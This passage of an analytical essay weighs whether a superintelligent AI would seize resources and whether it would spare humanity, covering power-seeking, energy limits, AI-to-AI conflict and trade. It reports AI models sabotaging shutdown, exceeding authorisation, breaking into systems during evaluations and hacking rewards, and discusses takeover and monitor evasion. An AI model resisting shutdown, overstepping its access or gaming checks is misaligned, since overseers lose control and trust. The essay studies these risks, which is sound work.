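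Whether an AI would have the motive for dominance in Premise 4 therefore depends partly on whether it has the means. A system with no realistic chance of prevailing over people would have little reason to try, and could do better by cooperating. If it became capable enough to succeed, it might have a strong reason to try, even though its objective hadn't changed. So good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave, unless the good behaviour comes from what the system values. But neither Tarsney nor the earlier theorists show that an AI would ever be able to prevail over people. That depends on its abilities, its access to the physical world and how well people organise against it.

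### Some resources or all of them

Most of Thorstad's case concerns how much power AIs would seek. People seek power in the sense that they want a salary, but few would rob a bank and almost none would try to rule the world. The argument Thorstad criticizes requires AIs to pursue resources to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that AIs would find resources useful. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly accept that continued operation or extra resources could help a system with its task, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention.

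An AI whose goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis needs no more computers once it has done so, but some goals can never be completed. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper on the thesis, quotes Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Pi has infinitely many decimals, so the AI could always use more computers. If it valued every extra digit equally, no number of computers would be enough.

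An agent with a finite objective, such as proving a theorem, can still be dangerous if it tries to be as certain as possible of success. It could keep checking its proof, build spare computers in case some fail, and guard against anyone switching it off. But each precaution adds less certainty than the one before, so even a slight concern for people, or any other small drawback, might stop the agent from taking more. The gains from pursuing an unlimited objective need not shrink, so they are harder to outweigh.

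Thorstad's account suggests that an AI could go badly enough wrong in two ways. It might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or it might care so much about another goal that a feasible amount of success would outweigh even a serious concern for people. In the earlier formula, own gain + w × the other's welfare, either w is too small or the gain is too large. A developer would have to prevent both, because teaching a system to care about people would not be enough if it also had an unlimited objective that it valued more.

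Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention one possible remedy, which is for an agent to accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in the 1950s. They doubt that this would be safe by itself, since building a second, more ruthless AI might also count as a good-enough plan. Still, the good-enough plans often include ones that people would find acceptable, and an agent that stops searching early is less likely to reach the extreme ones.

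An agent can also seek power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. People become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way. An AI and the people around it would be in that position if their plans needed the same land or electricity.

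### Gorillas did not train people

The comparison with gorillas is weakest on the point Carlsmith raised, that people build AI, whereas no ape chose what humans would care about. An agent with random objectives would probably be indifferent to people, but developers do not pick objectives at random. They choose what a system learns from and which behaviour to reward. After training a language model on human writing, they usually train it further to give answers that people, or other models applying written principles, judge helpful and harmless.

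Learning from human writing also removes some older reasons for alarm. Russell once imagined an AI that people ask to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would consider this plan. The model answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm. Thorstad concludes that we can't assume a superintelligent machine would take instructions so literally.

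This is good evidence against the idea that an AI would cause a disaster because it misunderstood a request. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do, because the question had an obvious right answer and the model had nothing to gain from a wrong one. An AI could also know what people want without giving it weight, just as a successful fraudster understands his victims' wishes but acts against them.

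#### Behaviour and objectives

The main reply to the objection from design is that training acts on behaviour, and different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It did well in training, but when they moved it to places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. While keys were useful only for opening chests, an agent that valued keys would have behaved much like one that valued chests, so rewarding good behaviour could not reliably separate the two. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

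Training can also reward the wrong thing. In another case that Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes. The agent put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any dry tomatoes, and stopped watering. Developers can correct such a mistake once they notice it, but some would be hard to notice. A system that knew its makers would reject its objectives would have a reason to hide them.

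Thorstad accepts these examples but denies that they support predictions of catastrophe. The systems in them were simple, and he expects broader training to reduce such errors, as broad experience does for people. He also distinguishes between being slightly wrong and being dangerously wrong. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

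He is right about the distinction, and the known examples fall far short of showing the degree of misalignment that premise 5 would need to produce a disaster. But wide training leaves a gap that more data can't fill, because developers can't safely give a system a real opportunity to overpower humanity and then correct it if it takes the opportunity. They have to rely on simulations, which the system might recognise, or on how it behaves when the stakes are lower. The first real opportunity would therefore be a new situation, which is where goal misgeneralisation appears.

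Human writing is also a mixed source of values. It records much kindness, including towards animals, as well as ambition, revenge and indifference. Developers select for helpfulness partly to correct for this, although commercial pressure may lead them to select for other traits too.

Tarsney leaves open whether alignment will be difficult. He notes that intelligence alone doesn't determine a system's final goals, so a capable system could have almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. It only concerns which goals are possible, so training could still make some much more likely than others. Researchers disagree about how reliably training does this.

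#### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton has proposed that developers try to make AI care about people as a mother cares about her baby. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a mother and baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one. He thinks trying to keep superintelligent machines submissive is hopeless, because they would get around any restraint. He also admitted he didn't know how to make AI care in this way.

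One of Omohundro's arguments supports the proposal. If agents tend to preserve their objectives, a system with a bad objective, such as the paperclip system, would be hard to correct, but an AI that really cared about people would also resist becoming one that didn't.

The analogy is less helpful for working out how to give an AI the right objective. Evolution produced maternal care because babies carry their mothers' genes, and nothing ties an AI's success to human welfare in that way. Maternal care also has limits. Mothers of many species abandon or even kill some of their young when food is short, and they may do nothing for other mothers' young. An AI would have to keep caring about everyone, even when that took a lot of resources.

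Babies also grow up to make their own decisions, while people might depend on an AI permanently. Pettit's objection to the kindly master would then apply, since people would live well only as long as the AI allowed it. A better model might be a parent who wants her children to run their own lives. An AI like that would have to value human autonomy as well as human welfare.

### What current systems do

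Experiments on current AI systems can show whether systems trained to be helpful ever seek resources or resist shutdown, but they can't settle what a far more capable system would do.

Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami tested for something close to resource-seeking in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). They had language models control simulated creatures that needed energy to survive. When energy was plentiful, the creatures often shared it. Under extreme scarcity, those run by the strongest models attacked others at rates of over 80%. The share that complied with an assigned task fell from 100% to 33% when the task required crossing lethal ground.

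These rates are high, and nobody had told the models to value survival. But the simulation resembles a survival game, and human writing contains many stories in which starving characters fight over food, so the models may have been imitating such stories. We can't tell from this result whether they would harm real people for resources while doing an ordinary job, but training for helpfulness had not removed the pattern from every setting.

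Experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown have produced conflicting results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told not to interfere. Some combinations of model and instructions led to sabotage in up to 97% of runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment. When they made it clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance they were studying disappeared. Much of what looked like self-preservation may therefore have been confusion about which instruction took priority. This is reassuring about motive, but an AI that undermines human control to finish its task could do harm even without any drive to survive.

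Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, compared 13 models more systematically. They scored each model on misaligned motives, on the capability to do harm and on its ability to escape monitoring, using 29 sets of tasks. The motives include power-seeking and self-preservation, but also curiosity beyond the assigned task, favouring AI interests over human ones, and flattery. They then multiplied the scores:

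risk = motive × capability × evasion.

Because the factors are multiplied, the score is low both for a very capable model with almost no misaligned motive and for a model that has bad motives but is always caught by monitors.

The researchers checked the risk score by running the models through 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful objective. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the objective and a separate AI monitor missed it. Across the models, the correlation between risk score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. For individual models in individual scenarios, it was 0.57.

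Three things weaken the higher figure as evidence. Five of the 13 models come from one developer, so their results are not fully independent. The scenarios also combined the same kinds of motive, capability and evasion that went into the score, which alone should produce some correlation. Finally, the motive score counts flattery as well as power-seeking, so the total is not a measure of resource-seeking.

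The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in evasion. This supports the objection that developers, unlike gorillas, can influence what they create. Additional training aimed at a model's particular weaknesses also reduced failures. But when Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, their misaligned motives got stronger along with their capabilities. The AI researcher Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to become ethical. These results don't support his claim, but the models are too few, and too far from superintelligence, to refute it.

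Events outside planned experiments are harder to interpret because nobody controlled the conditions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This resembles the agent with the bucket on its head more than an attempt to gain unlimited resources. It also fits the basic idea of instrumental convergence, that an agent may do something nobody asked for because it might help with the task.

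Two months later, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This shows that one of the most advanced developers had not managed to train the behaviour out. Exceeding authorisation is not the same as seeking power, however, and nothing in the report suggests that the model was indifferent to people. OpenAI was still able to test the model and keep it from the public, but that protection will last only while tests reveal the problem and the developer is willing to act on them.

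## What sparing people would cost an AI, and whether it would pay

If tests and safeguards fail and an AI that wants more resources comes to dominate people, it might still leave them alone. In the model that divides the world into regions, an agent strips resources from the region where people live only if the gain outweighs its concern for them. The second half of premise 5 therefore depends on how much an AI would lose by leaving people what they need, and how much it would be willing to lose for their sake.

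### Sunlight and waste heat

People need a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them, or roughly one part in 2.2 billion. The rest goes into space.

Nobody can collect that power yet, and the limits on energy use on Earth are much lower. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam put the energy people used in 2022 at about 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts. Almost all of it ends up as heat, because the energy that moves a car or runs a computer eventually warms the surroundings. So far this heat hardly matters, since it comes to 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the planet, compared with about 240 from the sunlight Earth absorbs.

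Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is 6,000 times present energy use. The number of times energy use would have to double before waste heat reached a share *s* of absorbed sunlight is therefore

log₂(6,000 × s).

For 1% this is 5.9 doublings, and for all of it 12.6.

A planet's temperature is steady only when it radiates as much energy as it takes in, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvins, or 15°C. If waste heat adds a fraction *f* to the absorbed sunlight, the new temperature is roughly

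288 × (1 + f)^(1/4).

| Doublings of present energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1.1% | 0.8°C |
| 10 | 17% | 12°C |
| 13 | 137% | 69°C |

The formula leaves out the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which traps more heat, so six doublings would probably warm the world by closer to 2°C than 0.8°C.

If energy use grows 1% a year, it doubles about every 70 years, and Balbi and Lingam calculate that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. The physicist Tom Murphy used 2.3% a year, a tenfold increase per century, and found that the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He meant to show that such growth has to stop, and told UC San Diego Today that this was not a prediction. If an AI economy doubled its energy use every year, the roughly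 thirteen doublings in Murphy's calculation would take thirteen years, but the arithmetic doesn't show that an AI would do this.

Solar power adds much less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but it needs land. On his blog, Do the Math, Murphy estimates that covering all the world's land with 20% efficient solar equipment would supply about 7,000 terawatts, which is 350 times present energy use, or between eight and nine doublings. An AI that switched to solar power to avoid overheating the planet could still have a use for the fields where people grow their food.

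### Why the early years matter most

A newly dominant AI would have to start with the computers, mines and factories on Earth. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. Their consumption would have to double almost nine times to match all the energy people use now, and about fifteen times to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight. An AI could be powerful enough to overrule people for a long period while still sharing a planet with them.

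In that period, an AI would have to give up a large share of its resources to spare people. Crops cover about 12% of the world's land, so an AI that was confined to Earth and wanted all the land for solar panels would give up about an eighth of it by leaving people their cropland. Once it could collect the Sun's whole output, it could leave Earth all its sunlight by giving up one part in 2.2 billion of that output. This would leave people more than the cropland alone would, but the share of the AI's resources given up would be more than 200 million times smaller.

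Collecting most of the Sun's power would take a *Dyson sphere*, a shell or swarm of solar collectors surrounding the Sun. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in 2013 that machines could dismantle Mercury for the material in about 31 years, assuming they could mine, build and replicate without human help. No such machines exist. Even on that optimistic schedule, people would have to live through decades while the AI's industry was still growing.

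An AI might also want the Sun for its matter. *On Eating the Sun*, a 2025 essay, points out that the Sun contains most of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the physical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy contained in its mass. If an AI took the Sun apart to build computers, leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere would no longer help people. The AI would have to light Earth artificially, which would take few of its resources but would require it to act deliberately to help people.

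### Soares's case that an indifferent AI would take everything

Soares argues in a 2023 essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an indifferent AI would have a reason to burn the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used. Some people expect an AI to ignore Earth because there is so much more energy elsewhere. Soares replies that an AI can use both the Sun and the living things on Earth, so the larger supply elsewhere is not a reason to spare them.

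He says, from memory, that burning everything on a square metre of land would yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. The figure is about right. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules. But Earth absorbs that much energy from the Sun in two days, and the Sun emits it in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Burning the biosphere would therefore save an advanced AI a couple of days at most, but an AI that gave people no weight at all would still do it to gain that time.

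Soares also argues that people would die even if the AI never touched the biosphere, because Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun or took it apart.

His third is that people could threaten the AI. They might be unable to defeat it themselves, but having built one superintelligence, they could build another that could be a serious rival. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring all of them closely enough to prevent this, especially if they tried to evade the monitoring.

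Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the discussion below the essay, doubts that monitoring would be so hard. He argues that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person without using much energy compared with what human bodies use. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts. Even if guarding them took ten times as much, that would be less than half of the power human civilization uses today, and about two parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output.

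Shulman's argument works for an AI that already has a large and secure industry. It is less reassuring if the AI has only just gained power over people and has few machines to spare. People living under permanent guard would also lose much of their autonomy, because the guards would have to keep them from ever building another advanced AI. They would survive much as gorillas do in a well-patrolled park, though the patrols would be there to protect the AI.

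#### A $77 request

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses a money analogy to make a case similar to Soares's. He calculates that an AI would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight. For Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, the same share would be $77. Arnault can afford that, but he will not send $77 to everyone who asks.

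Rich people do give away far more than that when they care about something. In 2019 Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this. He claims that where Arnault's money goes depends almost entirely on his wishes and very little on his wealth. Yudkowsky therefore refutes the idea that the solar system's size would be enough to protect people, but he leaves open whether an AI would want to protect them.

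Yudkowsky also disputes that most AIs would be content with a few gigawatts. He argues that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He thinks commercial pressure selects for systems that work hard at difficult problems, and gives OpenAI's o1 model as an example. In a 2024 security test, o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model searched the surrounding system, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer.

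This is good evidence that developers reward persistence, but o1's goal was limited. However, Yudkowsky's argument requires only that one AI among many have an unlimited objective and be strong enough to pursue it against the others.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, wrote a reply to Soares. Christiano agrees that an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He thinks Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by killing everyone, and guesses that it would increase the resources the AI could eventually get by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

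He reaches this conclusion by assuming that sparing people would mainly delay an AI. An AI that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect, which he considers a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay the expansion by about a month.

A month's delay matters so little because the resources in space are so vast and last so long. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move out of reach over billions of years, so an agent that sets out later can reach fewer of them. A month is only about one hundred-billionth of that time. These figures are very rough, but Christiano's argument would still hold if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

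If sparing people takes so few resources, he argues, an AI would do it if it cared about them even slightly. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100. Human societies spend far more than this on protecting the environment, and he thinks they would also spend more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. But by the same reasoning, an AI that slightly preferred people dead could act on that preference too.

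#### Likelier causes of death

Christiano thinks an AI might kill people for their resources out of pure indifference. But he thinks three other causes are more likely, and in each case sparing people would take much more than a billionth of the AI's resources.

He considers conflict between AIs the most likely of these. A few days' delay would barely change the total the AIs eventually got, but it could decide which of them got it. Suppose two rivals are each doubling their industry every month, and one pauses for three days to protect a city's water supply. It ends up about 7% smaller than its rival. If the larger one is likely to win and take everything, even an AI with considerable concern for people might not risk the pause.

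Soares expects conflicts over resources to be short, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, people have less to fear from a war between AIs but cannot hope to set one against another. Another participant in the discussion expects that even several competing AIs would cooperate against people. He points out that colonial powers constantly fought one another while they conquered other peoples.

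The second cause is weakness. An AI only just strong enough to take over might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out its threats. It might also be unable to make people harmless without killing them. Farmers could have put up better fences against thylacines, but paying bounties for dead ones was simpler. Contrary to a common intuition, people might therefore be in more danger from an AI that barely prevailed than from one too powerful for them to hurt.

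The third cause is that the AI might want something besides as many resources as possible. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it might dislike people.

An AI might also be impatient. If it values everything 10% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of everything that comes afterwards by about 0.8%. That is hundreds of millions of times more than a patient AI would lose, so a very slight concern for people would no longer be enough to save them. Christiano's estimate of what an AI would lose by sparing people therefore assumes a patient agent with no serious rivals.

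### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Soares considers much of this irrelevant because his essay was about an AI that does not care about people at all. The two agree that such an AI would probably kill everyone, but disagree about how likely an AI is to care so little.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. Christiano finds this far too confident. In a later exchange he pointed out that humans, the one intelligent species we can examine, give much more than a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures. He thinks even this single case makes it hard to believe that nearly all other minds would care a million times less.

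Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to an unusual history. People evolved in small groups made up mostly of relatives and allies, traded favours, and used empathy to understand one another. He expects a machine without that history to lack the kindness too. Christiano replies that a long list of causes suggests the opposite. If ten different things each made people a little kinder, other minds would probably have some causes of their own, though not the same ten. For AI systems, he suggests, these could include learning from the writing of kind people and being rewarded for treating users well.

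He also argues that messy values make a little kindness more likely. A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose that an AI's values have 100 separate parts, and that each independently has a 1% chance of including some concern for people. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

But if the parts all come from the same training process, they are not independent, and the chance could be much lower. Some parts might also work against people. A person who gives a little to an animal charity but eats meat every day does more to harm animals than to help them.

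Competition between AIs could wear away their concern for people, because AIs that devote no resources to people can grow faster. How fast this happens depends on how much growth an AI gives up to spare people. An AI that gives up a tenth of its growth would soon be overtaken, while one that gives up a billionth would fall behind so slowly that its rivals would hardly gain. The pressure to abandon people would therefore be strongest early on, when leaving them their land would slow an AI's growth the most.

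#### Reasons that do not depend on caring

An AI completely indifferent to people might still have selfish reasons to spare them. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that a superintelligent AI with feelings might treat people well in the hope that a more powerful successor would treat it the same way, and that it might preserve them in case they have qualities it could not recreate.

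Van Belle says he has "high" confidence in both principles but that there is no empirical evidence for any on his list. The hope of being treated well by a successor is a weak reason to spare people, since the successor would not be bound by what its predecessor had done. Insurance is a better reason, but it might not require many living people. Two laboratories are enough to preserve the smallpox virus, and an AI might think frozen cells and recorded brains were enough to preserve humanity.

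Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, take a stranger possibility seriously. An AI could not be certain that nobody more powerful would ever judge it by how it had treated people. It might later meet aliens who valued humanity, or it might be living in a simulation that someone had built to test it. If sparing people cost a billionth of its resources, even a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1% of them would justify the expense, since

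0.000001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸,

or ten times the cost.

Soares doesn't find the more elaborate versions of this argument convincing, though he grants that an AI might store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens. The same reasoning applies to any imaginary judge, including one who wants people dead, so it favors sparing people only if friendly judges are more likely than hostile ones. Greenblatt expects such reasons to make some difference but says it would be "totally insane" to depend on them.

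### Whether slight care would preserve people as they are

An AI that cared slightly about people might not do so in a way they would welcome. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. He expects such an AI to build an improved version of whatever it liked about people, which he counts as killing them. He suggests that people who wanted to preserve nature might also remake it to suit their tastes, for instance by removing the suffering of wild animals. Dog breeders similarly kept what they liked about wolves and produced breeds such as the French bulldog.

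Christiano replied that when ordinary people offer help to other creatures and find that the creatures hate it, they try something else. He thinks people who would go ahead anyway are unusual, and that they might include some utilitarians. He argued that an AI that gave even a little weight to what people wanted would learn very quickly that they didn't want to die, and that it could respect this without a complete theory of what is good for them.

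Carlsmith explains why in his essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, in which "Clippy" is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Classical utilitarianism holds that the best action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. An extremely powerful agent that took this to its limit would try to get the most happiness from each kilogram of matter. Human bodies are almost certainly not the best way to do that, so the agent would use everyone's atoms to build something happier, just as Clippy would use them to make paperclips.

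This shows that the formula used earlier, own gain + w × the other's welfare, doesn't specify whose welfare counts. If w applies to the welfare of the people who exist, killing them counts as a loss. If it applies to welfare in general, the agent can kill them and make up for it with happier beings elsewhere, and increasing w gives it more reason to do so. An AI that was kind in this second sense could be as dangerous as an indifferent one.

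Carlsmith thinks a different attitude, which he calls niceness, protects others. A nice agent gives weight to what others want because they want it, even if it would prefer them to want something else. It also respects boundaries. He imagines law-abiding people who spend their own money filling their homes with paperclips. Their neighbours may find this pointless, but most would agree that they have no right to stop it. A nice AI might find human lives just as pointless and still leave people their planet. Carlsmith is describing how people ought to behave, and he does not claim that AIs will be nice.

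Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing people alive but change them to suit itself. He still thought it would be hard for an AI to help people well, even if it meant to. Human wishes are often inconsistent, and people might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers who could make their present opinions permanent might do themselves the same kind of harm.

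A cautious AI could avoid this danger by giving people less help. It could leave them Earth and its sunlight and otherwise keep out of their affairs. Few things it could do for them would take fewer resources, and it would not have to decide what a good human life is. Keeping people's bodies alive without the rest of the planet would take even less, since they need only 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared slightly about people and wanted to use as few resources on them as possible might choose something like that, and most people would hate it.

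#### How likely they think extinction is

The participants' estimates reflect these disagreements. Greenblatt first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over. He later lowered this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. Yudkowsky and Soares remain far more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, they acknowledge that people might survive but call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

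These estimates are all personal judgements about something that has never happened, and none comes from a model that anyone could check. Greenblatt described his own as extremely rough. The wide range is still informative, because it shows how much researchers differ even when they agree that an AI takeover would be a disaster.

### What people spend on nature

Christiano's example of slight care is how people treat weaker creatures, and it can be tested against figures on spending. The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* estimates that governments and businesses spent $220 billion in 2023 on protecting, restoring and sustainably managing nature, about 90% of it public money. In the same year, $7.3 trillion went to activities that harm nature, more than thirty times as much.

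The ELD Initiative (2026), which helped produce the report, sums this up as the world spending $30 on destroying nature for every dollar it spends on protecting it. This wording makes the harm sound like the purpose of the spending. The $7.3 trillion consists of $2.4 trillion in public subsidies, almost half of them for fossil fuels, and $4.9 trillion in private finance for industries such as electricity, energy and basic materials. UNEP counts finance as "nature-negative" if the activity it funds could harm nature, so the total includes money spent on supplying people with electricity. It measures spending on activities that may harm other species incidentally.

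The $220 billion is also an imperfect measure of concern for animals. It includes sustainable farming and wastewater treatment, and much of it pays for things people want for themselves, such as clean rivers. But even a small part of it would support Christiano's argument. The ELD Initiative equates $571 billion with 0.5% of the world's annual output, so $220 billion is about 0.2%, or about two million times the one-billionth share that he thinks might be enough. If only 1% of the spending came from concern for other species, it would still be about 20,000 times that share.

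So people care about other species much more than slightly, by Christiano's standard. Yet they have driven many species towards extinction, because sparing an orangutan's forest costs people far more than a billionth of what its land and timber are worth to them. UNEP estimates that the world would have to spend $571 billion a year by 2030 to meet the commitments governments have already made on climate, land and wildlife. Governments and private investors together provide less than half of that.

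An AI that cared about people as much as people care about wildlife would therefore probably spare humanity once it had the resources of a solar system. But while it still needed Earth's land and energy, the same amount of care might leave people little better off than orangutans.

Human care for wildlife is also uneven. It goes mostly to animals that people find appealing, and it usually aims to save a species rather than each of its members. Few conservationists would object if a healthy population of 5,000 tigers never grew to 50,000. An AI with the same attitude to people could consider humanity saved if it kept a few thousand of them healthy in a reserve.

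## Whether usefulness and trade would protect people

An AI that did not care about people might still treat them well because they were useful to it, as farmers look after the few kinds of bee that pollinate their crops. On this view, a powerful AI would gain more by trading with people than by ruining them.

### Why people do not trade with ants

A common retort is that people don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that ants have plenty to offer, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, keeping pests off crops or looking for leaks behind walls. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She guesses that a colony that size would clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

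These are rough guesses, but she is right that force would not get the work done. People can kill ants and take their crumbs, but they can't make them clean a pipe. They also can't tell ants what they want done or that they would give something in return, and an ant may not remember a bargain for even five minutes. If people could explain that ants that left the kitchen would get honey in the garden and those that stayed would be poisoned, both sides would gain.

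The main obstacle to trading with ants is that people can't talk to them, whereas AI systems can already talk to people. But communication also makes coercion easier, since an AI could threaten people to get work out of them. Grace also concedes that ants can do things people can't, while AI may eventually do everything people do, so people might be less useful to AI than ants could be to people.

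Soares, whose essay was partly a response to Grace's, argues that a capable enough AI would not have to settle for the trading partners it found. People keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the materials in a cow into anything more useful. An AI that could turn the materials in people into better trading partners would take people apart to do it.

An AI could get the same materials elsewhere, so Soares's reply is stronger if it is about the land and energy that keep people alive. An AI could use these to run machines instead, but whether it would gain by doing so depends on how much human work is worth to it.

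### A trade that helps both sides

People could have something to sell even to an AI that was better at everything. This follows from *comparative advantage*, a principle usually credited to the economist David Ricardo, who set it out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade as long as they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make the other.

Suppose an AI has a robot that can either collect 100 units of energy or do 10 repairs in a day. A person can collect 10 units or do 5 repairs. The robot is better at both jobs, but each repair it does means collecting 10 fewer units of energy, while each repair the person does means collecting only 2 fewer.

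If the AI needs five repairs a day, it can use half the robot's day to do them or buy them from the person for, say, 6 units each.

| | Repairs the AI gets | Energy the AI keeps | Energy the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| With trade | 5 | 70 | 30 |

Both sides end up with 20 more units of energy. Any price between 2 and 10 units per repair would leave both better off, but at 3 units the AI would get most of the gain. As Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out, the principle of comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the benefits.

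#### When the rent is higher than the pay

The example leaves out the land a person needs to live on and grow food, which the AI could use for solar panels instead. Suppose the panels would yield 40 units a day, so the person has to pay 40 a day in rent. At 6 units per repair, the person earns only 30 a day. A price of 8 per repair would cover the rent and still leave the AI better off than doing its own repairs.

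Now suppose the AI finds a better use for the land, and the rent rises to 60 units. The AI will never pay more than 10 units for a repair, so the person can't earn more than 50. The AI gains 60 units and loses at most 50 by taking over the land. The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but can't earn enough from them to live on.

If the person owned the land and the AI respected that ownership, the person could lease part of it to the AI and might live well without doing any repairs. The standard argument for trade assumes that each side keeps what it owns unless it agrees to sell, so it gives no reason why an AI that could take the land for nothing would pay for it.

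A rough calculation suggests how high the rent could go on the land that feeds one person. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size, averaging 10 watts per square metre, would supply 20 kilowatts, or 200 times the power a human body runs on. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would sell for $24 a day, before paying for the panels. Most people live on less than that. Farmland rents for far less today because there is plenty of other land for solar panels, but an economy that kept doubling its energy use would eventually run short of land.

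The example also assumes that the AI has only one robot. A repair is worth up to 10 units because the robot's time is scarce, but the AI could make it less scarce by building more robots. If adding a robot used 20 units a day, including the units needed to build it, the AI would use only 2 units per repair. The person's five repairs would then be worth 10 units, no more than the person could have collected without trading.

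Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for a whole economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing expands, wages approach the value of the computing needed to do the same work. Some inessential work may be left to people, but their wages can fall as computing gets cheaper.

### What happened to horses

Draft horses were useful to people for thousands of years, and then engines replaced them. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives these figures for horses and mules in the United States:

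| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

The number of horses fell by 88% between 1920 and 1960. People had been wrongly predicting that machines would replace horses for a long time before that. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that within three years of the Liverpool to Manchester railway opening in 1830, the number of coaches running between the two cities each day fell from 29 to one. But the trains created so much work carrying people and goods to and from stations that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Engines in cars, lorries and tractors eventually replaced horses at nearly every task, not just the one that trains had taken over.

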